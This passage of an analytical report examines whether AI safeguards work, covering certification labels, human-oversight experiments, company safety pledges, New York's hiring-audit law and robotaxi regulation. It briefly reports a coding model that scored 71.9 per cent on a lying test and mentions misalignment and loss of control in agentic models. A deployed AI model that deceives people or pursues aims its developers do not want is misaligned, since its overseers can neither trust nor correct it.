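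The two findings on unlabelled products may both be right, because the participants had different information. De Almeida and colleagues stated that each unlabelled system "has not received a certification label", which some participants may have taken as a sign that it had failed the test or that its maker had avoided it. Pfeuffer showed no label, which people could interpret as a lack of information. Similarly, in the earlier study of AI projects, stating that there were no safeguards reduced support far more than not mentioning safeguards did. The 0.8-point effect of the label in the British experiment may therefore partly reflect distrust of the uncertified system used for comparison.

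A company that expects a red rating, such as one with no safeguards, can gain by leaving its product unlabelled, but only if shoppers aren't suspicious. If shoppers assumed that companies left off labels to hide bad ratings, companies with green products would display their labels, companies with yellow products would then display theirs to avoid being taken for red, and only companies with red products would leave theirs off. The participants who rated unlabelled products as middling did not make this assumption.

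### Adverse selection

In all these experiments, the researchers decided which products had labels. In a voluntary scheme, companies decide whether to apply, and those most eager to apply may be those that most need to reassure people. Economists call this *adverse selection*. The usual example is health insurance, which is most attractive to people who expect to fall ill.

Benjamin Edelman's *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications* (2011) compared websites that held privacy seals with those that did not, using ratings from SiteAdvisor, a service that tested websites for problems such as spam and harmful downloads. Of the sites certified by TRUSTe, then the best-known issuer, 5.4 per cent were untrustworthy by these ratings, compared with 2.5 per cent of uncertified sites. The difference remained among complex commercial sites, so it was not merely because simple, harmless sites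 had no use for a seal. Sites with a rival seal from BBBOnLine, run by the Better Business Bureau, were slightly more trustworthy than average.

A visitor who took TRUSTe's seal as a sign of a safer site would have been wrong on average, although nearly 95 per cent of certified sites were still acceptable. SiteAdvisor also tested for somewhat different problems than the seal covered, since a site can follow its stated privacy policy and still send too much email.

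Edelman's explanation combines lax standards with unequal demand. A famous retailer gains little from a seal because customers already trust it, while an obscure site with something to hide may gain a lot. Careful checks would reject many of the bad applicants, but an issuer that mostly takes applicants' word lets them through, so the seal appears disproportionately on sites it should have excluded. An issuer paid by the companies it certifies also has a financial reason not to check closely.

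This can turn a weak certificate into a misleading one. In the earlier example of two audits, the auditor examined all 100 deployers, and even a lax certificate slightly raised the chance that a deployer's safeguards worked. Suppose instead that deployers choose whether to apply. Those with working safeguards already have good reputations, so only half of the 40 apply, while 90 per cent of the other 60 do. The pass rates stay the same. Either auditor passes 95 per cent of applicants with working safeguards, and the strict auditor passes 20 per cent of the rest while the lax one passes 80 per cent.

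The lax and strict auditors each certify 19 working safeguards, but the lax auditor also certifies about 43 non-working ones, and the strict auditor about 11.

| Auditor | Chance that a certified safeguard works | Chance that an uncertified safeguard works |
|---|---|---|
| Strict | 64% | 30% |
| Lax | 31% | 56% |

A claimant who preferred the deployers with lax certificates would therefore be choosing the worse group. Deployers with non-working safeguards are 1.8 times as likely to apply as the others (90 per cent against 50), so certified deployers are the better group only if the auditor is more than 1.8 times as likely to pass a working safeguard as a non-working one. The strict auditor is 4.75 times as likely to do so, but the lax auditor is only about 1.2 times as likely.

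Buyers' reactions affect which companies apply for certification. If labelled products reduce trust in unlabelled ones, as de Almeida and colleagues found, even careful companies with good reputations have a reason to apply. Once they apply as readily as careless companies, a lax certificate becomes almost uninformative again. If buyers instead treat unlabelled products as average, as Pfeuffer's participants did, careful companies lose less by not applying, so the selection problem is more likely to persist. A government could make certification compulsory, but a lax auditor would still pass four in five of the safeguards that don't work.

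## Tests of whether human oversight prevents errors and bias

The bankers' review at the German savings bank did not improve the AI's advice, but the study was small and other reviewers may do better. This matters beyond banking because European law will require human oversight of many AI systems.

### What Article 14 requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires companies that supply high-risk systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively during use. The European Commission's *AI Act*, an overview of the law, gives examples of such systems, including software that sorts CVs or scores people for credit. The oversight is meant to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, notice when it goes wrong, interpret its output, and override or stop it. The system must also help them stay aware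 of *automation bias*, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. Under another article, deployers must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

These duties were due to start in August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026, they will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses that the Act lists, which include hiring, credit and public benefits. They will apply from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own safety laws. The delay was partly because technical standards were late. By October 2026 the standards bodies had published only one, on quality management, so suppliers still had no official standard for oversight.

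Article 14 describes what overseers must be able to do but sets no minimum for how many errors they must catch. The European Commission's own research body has tested whether people with these powers prevent harm.

### The Joint Research Centre experiment

*The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. The researchers first had 528 Italians and Germans do two tasks. In one, participants added up sets of four numbers for five minutes. In the other, they received a loan of 100 units, which grew to 300, and decided how much to pay back.

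These people became the "applicants" for jobs and loans. The researchers trained two kinds of AI on their results. The "generic" AI used age, education, income, an interview score, gender and nationality, and it strongly favoured men and slightly favoured Germans. The "fair" AI left out gender and nationality.

In the summer of 2023, 1,411 professionals in hiring and banking chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs. Of these professionals, 460 decided without AI, 474 saw the fair AI's grades and 477 saw the generic AI's. The researchers paid the professionals according to how many sums their chosen applicant had solved or how much the applicant had repaid, and warned those who used the generic AI that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

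Professionals followed the discriminatory AI as often as the fair one, so the warning made no detectable difference. They didn't follow either very closely. Even when the AI graded one applicant two steps above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected by chance.

Without AI, the professionals slightly favoured women, choosing the woman about 54 per cent of the time when a man and a woman were otherwise alike. The fair AI removed this preference. The generic AI moved choices towards men and Germans and away from Italians. It is less clear whether it produced discrimination against women. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, a 2024 conference paper by the same researchers, says that it did. The longer report's detailed analysis describes the overall change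 as a smaller bias against men, and finds a bias against women only among male professionals. The researchers chart these shifts but don't state their size.

Oversight therefore did not prevent the generic AI from discriminating. It also added human bias to decisions made with the fair AI, since German professionals who used it still favoured Germans over Italians.

The professionals' reluctance to follow advice probably limited the harm. The generic AI gave gender its highest weight, so following its advice exactly would have harmed women much more. But the same reluctance weakened the effect of the fair AI's advice just as much. Overseers are supposed to notice which outputs are bad, but these professionals discounted good and bad ones alike.

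Bankers with the generic AI chose borrowers who repaid 109.8 units on average, but would have got 119.8 by always following its advice. Bankers without AI got 109.1, about what they would have got by choosing at random. The AI's advantage is probably exaggerated, because the researchers trained it on the same applicants it then graded.

Afterwards, the professionals rated the generic AI as no less fair than the fair one, even though they had read which kind they were using. Those who said they had relied on the AI were no more likely to have followed it. An office therefore can't rely on reviewers' own accounts to find out whether its review works.

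The experiment differs from real hiring in that professionals knew only six facts about each applicant, the stakes were a few euros, and nobody paid them to avoid discrimination. In interviews, 13 of them discussed how they would behave at work. They saw their role as representing their employer and were unwilling to challenge its guidelines, which suggests that real overseers may also put up with a biased system if it suits the organisation.

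### When a human improves on the AI

A broader review suggests that these professionals were not unusual. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did better than people working alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. The losses came in tasks that involved choosing between options, while combinations did relatively better at creating content.

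The effect of combining people and AI depended heavily on which performed better alone. When people outperformed the AI, the combination performed 0.46 standard deviations better than people alone. When the AI outperformed people, adding a person made performance 0.54 standard deviations worse than the AI alone. In an experiment on identifying birds, people were right 81 per cent of the time, the AI 73 per cent and the two together 90 per cent. In another, on spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55 per cent of the time, the AI 73 per cent and the two together 69 per cent.

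This is probably because people who are good at a task can also tell when the AI has got it wrong. Organisations have most reason to adopt AI where it outperforms their staff, but that is also where a human reviewer is most likely to make the results worse. The experiments date from 2020 to mid-2023, and AI has since overtaken people at many more tasks.

However, the average understates the value of oversight as a safeguard. An office that has already decided to use AI needs to know whether adding a human reviewer gives better results than the AI alone. Where people are better than the AI, the combination can fall short of the best human performance and still prevent many of the AI's errors.

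### A Danish job portal

Recruiters at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, seem to be this more useful kind of reviewer. They search a database of more than 180,000 CVs for people to contact about a vacancy. Since 2023, an AI system has shown them 100 suggestions before they search, which they can use or ignore. In *Human, Algorithm, or Both*, Kaya and Bogers (2026) analysed 58,765 vacancies over 27 months.

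They measured gender balance by dividing a woman's chance of selection by a man's, so 1 means equal chances and 0.8 means a woman in the database was 80 per cent as likely to be selected as a man. For the AI alone, they calculated what this ratio would have been if Jobindex had automatically contacted the AI's top suggested candidates.

| Who selected the candidates | Woman's chance relative to a man's |
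|---|---|
| AI alone (top suggestions) | 0.699 |
| Recruiters who ignored the AI's list | 0.813 |
| Recruiters who used the AI's list, all candidates contacted | 0.854 |
| – candidates they took from the list | 0.791 |
| – candidates they found by searching afterwards | 0.876 |

Recruiters who used the AI contacted the most balanced groups of candidates, but their advantage over recruiters who ignored it was only 0.041, which the paper's text wrongly gives as 0.063. The AI may not have caused this difference, because Kaya and Bogers did not assign vacancies at random. Recruiters decided when to use the AI's list, partly based on the industry and how difficult the vacancy seemed. For the vacancies where they used it, the AI's own top suggestions scored 0.710, slightly better than its average, so balanced groups of candidates may have been easier to find for these vacancies.

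There is better evidence that recruiters corrected the AI's suggestions. In the vacancies where they used the list, the candidates they took from it had a ratio of 0.791, compared with 0.710 for the AI's top suggestions. Both figures cover the same vacancies, so differences between vacancies cannot explain the gap. Balance also improved as recruiters looked more closely, from 0.734 among the candidates they saw to 0.783 among those whose details they opened and 0.854 among those they contacted.

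Kaya and Bogers suggest that seeing the AI's list made recruiters' later searches fairer. A simpler possibility is that recruiters had already taken a disproportionate number of men from the list, leaving a higher proportion of women among the suitable candidates still to be found.

Gender balance is also only one aspect of a good decision. The portal has no data on whom employers hired, and the ratio compares women and men in the whole database, not only those qualified for a vacancy. However, the more balanced groups responded no less favourably to recruiters' messages. Kaya works for Jobindex, which has an interest in the result, although the paper does report that Jobindex's AI favoured men.

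### How many errors a reviewer must catch

A human reviewer can correct many of an AI's errors and still increase the total by overturning correct decisions. Suppose an AI makes 1,000 yes-or-no decisions, of which 100 are wrong. A reviewer corrects 30 per cent of the wrong ones, which leaves 70 errors, but also overturns 4 per cent of the 900 correct ones, which adds 36. The total is then 106 errors, six more than without the review.

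If the reviewer corrects a share *c* of the wrong decisions and overturns a share *w* of the correct ones, the number of errors left is

100(1 − *c*) + 900*w*.

If 10 per cent of a system's decisions are wrong, human review reduces the number of errors only if the percentage of errors the reviewer catches is more than nine times the percentage of correct decisions the reviewer overturns. A reviewer who overturns 4 per cent of the correct decisions must catch more than 36 per cent of the errors. One who catches 30 per cent of the errors must overturn fewer than 3.3 per cent of the correct decisions.

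| Errors caught | Correct decisions overturned | Errors left out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| No review | No review | 100 |
| 30% | 4% | 106 |
| 30% | 2% | 88 |
| 60% | 4% | 76 |
| 90% | 4% | 46 |
| 90% | 10% | 100 |

If an AI gets 10 of every 100 decisions wrong, a reviewer who corrects nine of those errors but also overturns one in ten of the correct decisions adds nine new errors. The announcement that "a human catches 90 per cent of the AI's mistakes" can therefore be true even when the review leaves the error rate unchanged.

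Reducing errors through human review becomes harder as the AI improves. If the AI gets a share *e* of its decisions wrong, a reviewer may correct a share *c* of those errors but also overturn a share *w* of the correct decisions. Review reduces errors only if *c* ÷ *w* is greater than (1 − *e*) ÷ *e*. If the AI is wrong 30 per cent of the time, *c* must be more than about 2.3 times *w*. If it is wrong 2 per cent of the time, *c* must be more than 49 times *w*, so a reviewer who catches half the errors can overturn only about one in a hundred correct decisions before review increases the total number of errors.

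Review reduces errors only if more than half of the reviewer's reversals are right. In the first example, 30 of the 66 reversals, or 45 per cent, are right. The German bankers departed from the AI on 30 per cent of loans and were 3 percentage points less accurate than it was, which implies that about 45 per cent of their departures were right too.

This arithmetic treats all errors as equally bad, which they often aren't. Suppose all 1,000 decisions are refusals of a benefit. The reviewer in the first example gives 30 people money they are owed and 36 people money they are not. If a wrongful refusal does more than 1.2 times as much harm as a wrongful payment, the review is worth having even though it increases the number of errors. A family that can't pay its rent would probably say it does. But an office that justifies review this way should say so, because the review makes its decisions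 more lenient rather than more accurate.

### What reviewers need

Differences in what the human overseers could see probably explain much of the difference between the two hiring studies. The professionals in the Joint Research Centre experiment saw the same facts as the generic AI, so they could disagree with it only by weighing those facts differently. They chose no better than chance, and their own preferences influenced the result. The Danish recruiters had more information for judging candidates, since they could read whole CVs and search for people the AI had missed. They also saw less information that invites prejudice, because the portal hid names, photographs and gender.

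Explaining the AI's reasoning is a poor substitute for such information. The professionals saw how the AI had graded each characteristic, and in the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues reviewed, explanations made no detectable difference to how well people and AI performed together. An opinion piece in The Parliament Magazine describes an experiment in which people didn't learn to disregard bad recommendations even after an explanation and several rounds of practice. At the benefits office, an official learns something the AI didn't know by telephoning a former employer, not by reading the AI's reasons for its answer.

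Reviewers also need the authority to act on what they find. The EDPS's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a paper by the EU's data-protection supervisor, gives the example of the algorithm that standardised British exam grades in 2020. An external group advised the regulator but could not change how it used the algorithm. Formal power may not be enough if reviewers fear the consequences of overruling a system that later turns out to be right. The law firm Fox Rothschild (2025) therefore includes freedom to intervene "without fear of repercussions" in its summary of the supervisor's advice. But having authority doesn't ensure that reviewers use it well. The hiring and banking professionals could overrule the AI whenever they liked, and did so constantly.

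Human oversight can fail when the overseer has too little time, even if every other condition is met. In 2018 a self-driving car killed Elaine Herzberg, a pedestrian in the United States. According to The Parliament Magazine, the car had been driving itself for almost 20 minutes and alerted its human operator 0.2 seconds before the collision. Nobody can take control of a car in that time. At Jobindex, managers tell recruiters to spend less time on each vacancy in busy periods, and Kaya and Bogers suggest this is one reason gender balance varied from month to month.

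Training is harder to get right than the AI Act implies. The Act calls for overseers to be aware of automation bias, but the professionals in the Joint Research Centre experiment knew that their AI might discriminate and still followed it as often as other participants followed a fair one. Their main problem was relying on the AI too little, not automation bias. Experience does not necessarily prevent overreliance either. The EDPS cites a study of 27 radiologists who read mammograms with an AI's suggestions. When the suggestions were wrong, accuracy fell significantly at every level of experience.

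Feedback may help more than warnings. The professionals Gaudeul and colleagues interviewed wanted feedback on whether their decisions had turned out well and clearer guidance on when to overrule the AI. Danish recruiters can at least see how many of the people they contact respond positively. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal paper, argues that the Act's focus on suppliers neglects how a system's design and surroundings cause automation bias. That seems right, because a supplier can display a warning but doesn't set the reviewer's daily target.

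Finally, reviewers need incentives to look for errors. Paying people for picking applicants who perform well, as the Joint Research Centre did, gives them no reason to resist an AI that is accurate but discriminatory. A good AI can also make reviewers lazy. Kaya and Bogers describe research by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua in which experienced recruiters benefited from a lower-quality AI, apparently because they stopped concentrating when the AI was better. So an office that improves its AI may need to do more to keep its reviewers alert, even though they have fewer errors to find.

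Organisations control most of these conditions. At Jobindex, differences between individual recruiters accounted for only 2.7 per cent of the variation in gender balance, so replacing one recruiter with another would have changed little. Kaya and Bogers think this may be because the recruiters all use the same search system.

### Oversight as a justification for flawed systems

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), the legal scholar and computer scientist Ben Green examined 41 policies and argued that people generally cannot provide the oversight these policies require. He also argued that requiring oversight does harm by making flawed algorithms seem acceptable. Officials can adopt a system they would otherwise have to reject, on the grounds that a human will catch its mistakes, and they and the vendor can blame that human when the system fails.

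The Danish recruiters improved on the AI's suggestions, and The Parliament Magazine mentions child-welfare experts who corrected an algorithm's bad advice, so the first part of this argument is too sweeping if it means that oversight never works. But Green needs only the weaker claim that nobody should assume oversight works until someone has tested it, which the Joint Research Centre experiment and the meta-analysis both support.

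The second part, that oversight makes flawed systems seem acceptable, needs different evidence, because the studies in this section measure protection, not acceptance. Gaudeul and colleagues did not ask applicants whether a human's involvement reassured them, and Kaya and Bogers did not ask jobseekers. The studies of acceptance mostly involved other people and tasks, such as British survey respondents choosing between visa systems. Together, the two groups of studies show that a human can reassure people in one setting and fail to protect them in another, but they don't show how often both happen in the same system. The German bank study measured both protection and acceptance, but on a small scale.

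Green proposes that before an agency adopts an algorithm, it should have to show that using one is appropriate and that evidence supports its planned oversight. The public would then have a say. *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act* argues that testing must also continue once a system is in use. While the AI Act was still a proposal, the piece in The Parliament Magazine called for compulsory randomised trials of oversight in high-risk systems, and for keeping a system out of use if humans could not prevent its biases. The EU adopted the Act without that requirement.

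## How announced safeguards have held up in practice

Few deployers run trials of their own safeguards, so outsiders usually have to judge them from what companies publish and what regulators, auditors and campaigners find. Such records exist for AI companies' safety pledges, a New York City law on hiring software and two operators of driverless taxis.

### Pledges to the White House

In 2023, 15 AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, and Apple joined them in 2024. The commitments included having testers attack their models to find dangerous behaviour, reporting publicly on what the models can and can't do, and protecting model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft. The 2023 pledges came with no means of monitoring them, but companies in the White House Accord of 2026 have agreed to hire outside auditors.

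In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken word for word from the original text. A company got a point for each indicator if its own public documents, up to the end of 2024, showed that it had met it. Two of the researchers scored every company separately and at first agreed on only 76 per cent of the scores, partly because many of the commitments were vague.

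OpenAI had the highest score, with 25 of the 30 points, or 83 per cent. Anthropic had 80 per cent and Google 77. The average was 53, and Apple came last with 13. Companies did worst on securing model weights, where the average was 17 per cent and 11 of the 16 scored zero. (The paper also gives this average as 22.9 per cent, but only the lower figure fits the individual scores. Three companies got two of the three points for security, and two others can have got only one each, which makes 8 points out of a possible 48.)

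These scores measure disclosure, so a company that got a zero may have acted without saying so. Only one of the eight commitments, the one on public reporting, required companies to publish anything, and a company that guards its weights well might keep quiet to avoid helping thieves. But each of the three points for security was earned by at least one company, so companies can evidently disclose something about these precautions.

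High scores can mislead too. The commitment on marking AI-generated sound and images had the highest average, 92 per cent, partly because eight companies that make no such models received full marks. Meta got its point for protecting children because it works with two child-protection organisations, although Wang and colleagues note that encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. Every company reported its models' capabilities, which it would want to advertise anyway. The study also has no scores from before 2023, so it can't show that the pledges changed what any company did.

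### Weakened promises

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally if their systems approached certain dangers. Some now make a pause depend on what their competitors do.

Seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators for the Future of Life Institute's index, using evidence up to 3 June 2026. Anthropic got a C+, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C. xAI in the United States, DeepSeek in China and Mistral in France failed. By the experts' grades, the leading companies are better at telling the public about their precautions than at having adequate ones. The top three all did best on sharing information, with grades from B− to B+, but no company got more than a D+ for existential safety, which concerns keeping control of very advanced AI.

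The grades depend heavily on who gave them. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* points out that several of the experts share the concerns about AI risk that the institute campaigns on. Four of the nine companies did not answer the institute's questionnaire, which may have lowered their marks for openness. Mistral objected that the method penalises companies that release their models openly and let customers add their own controls. The finding about pause pledges is less open to such doubt, because anyone can compare a company's old and new policies.

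The best-documented case is Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which had committed the company to adopt specified safeguards when a model reached specified capabilities, and otherwise to pause. In February 2026 a new version dropped the commitment to pause. Explaining the change, Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, wrote that it had created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", though he did not think Anthropic had made unreasonable judgements as a result (quoted in Gallagher, *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*). If he is right about the pressure, a strict pledge can undermine the measurements it depends on when the company that would have to pause also does the measuring.

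Anthropic made this change openly, so it did not deceive anyone. But some people may have accepted its development of more powerful models because it had promised to stop if they became too dangerous. A 2024 survey would have recorded their acceptance, and that result would not have changed when Anthropic dropped the promise in 2026. A company can therefore gain acceptance by announcing a safeguard and keep that acceptance after withdrawing it.

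### Disputed releases

Gallagher's article also describes three releases in which companies failed to follow safety policies that were still in force, according to the Midas Project, a watchdog group. The companies gave different answers to these accusations.

In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first model it had rated "high" for cybersecurity capability. Midas says that under OpenAI's framework, this rating required safeguards against misalignment, in which a model pursues aims that its developers do not want. OpenAI replied that the wording was "ambiguous" and that it had meant the requirement only for models that can also work on their own for long periods. It also said it has no robust way to test for that ability, which means that under its reading, it cannot reliably tell when the safeguards are required.

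In the same month, Google updated Deep Think, a reasoning mode of its Gemini 3 model. The update scored 84.6 per cent on a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1 per cent for Gemini 3 Pro. Google's framework calls for new risk evaluations when performance increases materially. A spokesperson first said that Deep Think ran on the older model and was covered by the existing evaluations, but later said that Google had done additional ones. A week later, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own safety documentation. This led Midas to suspect that the updated Deep Think had been running on the new model.

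xAI's policy of August 2025 contained an unusually clear rule: it would not deploy a model that lied more than half the time on a test called MASK. A week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, which had a score of 71.9 per cent. xAI said the rule did not apply because the model was for coding. Gallagher replies that the risk of losing control may be greater with models that act on a user's behalf, as coding models do.

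These are one group's allegations, and the companies' answers come from the same article, which doesn't show that any of the three models caused harm. Even xAI's numerical limit left room for dispute, because the company could decide which models it covered. Each dispute was about how the company interpreted its own rule, and no independent body had the authority to resolve it before the model was released.

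### New York's bias audits

A law can take some of that discretion away. Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required employers who use certain automated tools in hiring or promotion to commission an independent bias audit every year. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) explains that they must also post a summary of the results on their website and notify candidates that the tool is in use. The penalty is up to $1,500 per violation per day.

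The audit required by Local Law 144 compares how often a hiring tool selects people of different sexes and ethnic groups. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which 100 men and 100 women apply and the tool advances 50 men and 40 women. The selection rates are 0.5 and 0.4, so the women's *impact ratio* is 0.4 ÷ 0.5, or 0.8. American regulators have traditionally treated a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination. However, the law sets no minimum, and an employer can comply even if the ratios it publishes are very low. Some early news reports wrongly said that companies now had to prove their software "isn't sexist or racist".

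Few employers published audit reports or notices to candidates. For *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024), 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers in the autumn of 2023 as if they were looking for a job, spending up to half an hour on each employer. The researchers checked the students' findings and counted 18 audit reports and 13 notices. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York at the time, 14 had posted an audit.

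These figures do not show that the other employers broke the law. Some may not have used such a tool. Others may have notified candidates by email, posted an audit where the students couldn't find it, or been waiting for an auditor. Employers can also decide for themselves whether the law covers them. It covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion reached another way. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' questions, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

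Under this definition, an employer doesn't need an audit if its recruiters weigh the software's score equally with other evidence. Outsiders can't see how recruiters weigh the score, so the employer's account of one safeguard, human review, can exempt it from another, the audit. Two employers could use the same software, and only one would have to publish an audit.

The audits that employers published may not be representative. Only nine of the 386 impact ratios that Wright and colleagues collected from them were below 0.8, but auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below that level. Some of these auditors had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to post it. One employer removed a report that showed ratios below 0.8 in two areas, although it may have done so because it stopped using the tool in New York.

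Employers have a financial reason to hide bad results. At one violation a day, the penalty for not posting an audit is at most about $547,500 a year, while a published report of bias could be used in a more expensive discrimination case. Job applicants in New York still can't safely treat a missing audit as a sign of bad results, as suspicious shoppers might treat a missing label, because a missing audit has so many innocent explanations.

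The published audits also have gaps. Gerchick and colleagues analysed 116 of them, all they could find up to November 2024, and found audits for only about 2 per cent of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue. Many applicants' sex or ethnicity was missing from the data, so the true impact ratios could be higher or lower than the published ones. Suppose another 40 people in the example above had applied without stating their sex, and the tool had advanced 10 of them. If all 40 were women, the women's selection rate would be 50 out of 140 and their impact ratio would fall from 0.8 to 0.71. If all 40 were men, it would rise to 0.93.

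For tools that score candidates, the audit compares the share of each group that scores above the median. This may have little to do with who gets an interview. If an employer interviews only the top tenth, men and women could be equally likely to score above the median while most of the people it interviews are men.

### Who checked the audits

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published a review of its first two years of enforcement and called the system "ineffective". The department relied mainly on complaints, but when the Comptroller's staff made test calls to the city's hotline, 75 per cent never reached the department, according to DLA Piper. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that one caller was told to take the complaint to the employer.

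The department had also reviewed 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, on matters such as auditor independence and data quality. The department had listed these companies because researchers had already found their published audits. They were therefore among the employers most visibly trying to comply, and the review did not cover employers that had posted no audit.

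In its reply, the department said there was no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that it lacked the resources to do more than respond to complaints. A lack of complaints proves little when most of the test calls went astray, and applicants may not know that software assessed them in the first place. The department accepted 10 of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It declined, however, to study why it got so few complaints or to set up a process for finding violations without them. (Timko and Schmidt work for a firm that sells bias audits, so they have an interest in stricter enforcement.)

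Since then, the city has given the department more money and staff. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) warns the firm's clients to expect more aggressive enforcement, including on algorithmic decisions. Columbia News Service's *City’s Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) reports that the law had led some employers to avoid the tools altogether even when nobody was enforcing it. Whether this helped applicants depends on how fairly those employers' recruiters chose without the software, and no law requires employers to publish audits of their recruiters' decisions.

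*Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (Cunningham and Witt, 2026) describes a Connecticut law, due to take effect in October 2027, that draws on New York's. It requires employers to notify people about their hiring software, the more visible part of New York's law, but does not require a bias audit. Courts may still consider evidence of anti-bias testing when an employer faces a discrimination claim. That could encourage real testing, or judges could come to accept the mere existence of tests as evidence of fairness, as American judges did with grievance procedures.

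### Two robotaxi companies

Driverless taxis fail in public, where passers-by can film them, and in California they need permits that the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) can suspend immediately. This makes it easier to see how a failure affects their permission to operate.

On 2 October 2023, a hit-and-run driver in San Francisco threw a pedestrian into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The Cruise car struck the pedestrian and then tried to pull over, which is normally a precaution. According to the California DMV, the manoeuvre increased the risk of further injury and may have caused some. The department also said that Cruise "failed to disclose" the manoeuvre at a meeting the next day, and that the omission made it harder to evaluate the cars' safety. Cruise said it had shared its video promptly.

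On 24 October 2023, the California DMV suspended Cruise's permits for driverless testing and public service and set no date for reinstating them (*DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension*, 2023). Cruise then stopped its driverless service across the United States.

Waymo publishes comparisons of its crash record with that of human drivers. By its own analysis, which Fortune reported in November 2026, its cars had been in 82 per cent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers over more than 270 million driverless miles. In the same month, California barred it from freeways. Paoletto (2026), in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*, reports that three of its cars had driven into a closed construction area on Highway 101 and that another had tried to pass highway patrol officers who were slowing traffic. The DMV said that cars had kept entering construction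 zones even after Waymo took corrective action.

Waymo said that there were no injuries or collisions in the construction area, which is probably true. But the DMV had to decide whether the cars could cope with roadworks, and the crash comparison was not enough to decide that. A car that drives into a construction zone without hitting anyone adds nothing to the count of injury crashes, however dangerous the mistake. An average over all driverless miles can also hide a problem that occurs only on freeways. The comparison may still be good evidence that Waymo's cars are safer overall.

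Waymo kept its permission to drive on other roads. The freeway restriction will last until Waymo corrects the problems, according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026). The company also paused freeway rides in its other markets, where the order did not apply. Safety problems have halted its California freeway rides twice in 2026, according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*.

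The DMV's complaint about the missing information gives some support to the idea that regulators treat companies more leniently when they are open, since a regulator can't limit a restriction to one kind of road if it doesn't know what went wrong. But the Cruise crash seriously injured someone and the Waymo incidents did not, which could explain the harsher response by itself. Both cases also concern a regulator's permission, so they don't show whether passengers or other road users changed their minds.

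One company's failure can also affect its competitors. On the day of Cruise's suspension, San Francisco's city attorney, David Chiu, used it to renew his call for the state to reverse the expansion of driverless cars in general (San Francisco City Attorney, *City Attorney statement on DMV suspension of Cruise autonomous vehicles*, 2023). The city had raised safety objections before the crash, however, so the suspension gave Chiu an argument but did not cause his distrust.

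### The risks of safety theater

The best-supported criticism of safety theater is that it leads people to rely on protection that is not there. At the German savings bank, mentioning a banker made customers follow the advice more often, although the bankers had not improved it. Nobody seems to have measured the same effect in a deployed system, for instance by checking whether claimants appeal less often after an office announces a review. In New York, the law could have reassured only applicants who had heard of it, and some of them may have relied on news reports that exaggerated its requirements.

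Empty safeguards might also shift blame to the people who operate them, as Ben Green argues. This is plausible, but none of the cases above includes a reviewer who took the blame. Local Law 144 creates a related problem by making employers responsible for auditing software that they mostly lease, while the vendors keep the data and code needed for a thorough audit. An employer could therefore be held accountable for a bias it had no means of finding.

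The idea that an ineffective safeguard reduces pressure for an effective one is mostly conjecture, because nobody knows what New York would have done without Local Law 144. Gallagher points out that recent laws in California and New York State require AI companies to publish safety frameworks and follow them, but leave most of the content to the companies. This may mean that the voluntary frameworks took the place of stricter rules, but it may also mean, as she acknowledges, that no stricter law could have passed. There is also some evidence against the idea, since the audits published under Local Law 144 gave researchers and the Comptroller something specific to criticise, and the city promised better enforcement as a result.

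Careful companies may suffer if competitors get the same credit for doing less. Defending the end of Anthropic's pause commitment, its chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, said that the company couldn't make unilateral promises while competitors were "blazing ahead". This is evidence of how Anthropic saw its position, but the company was justifying its own decision, and nobody has measured how much keeping the commitment would have hurt it. The evidence from New York is a little stronger. Auditors there describe clients who chose to stay silent, which is unsurprising because publishing an unfavourable audit gives an employer's opponents material for a lawsuit, and staying silent has so far carried little risk.

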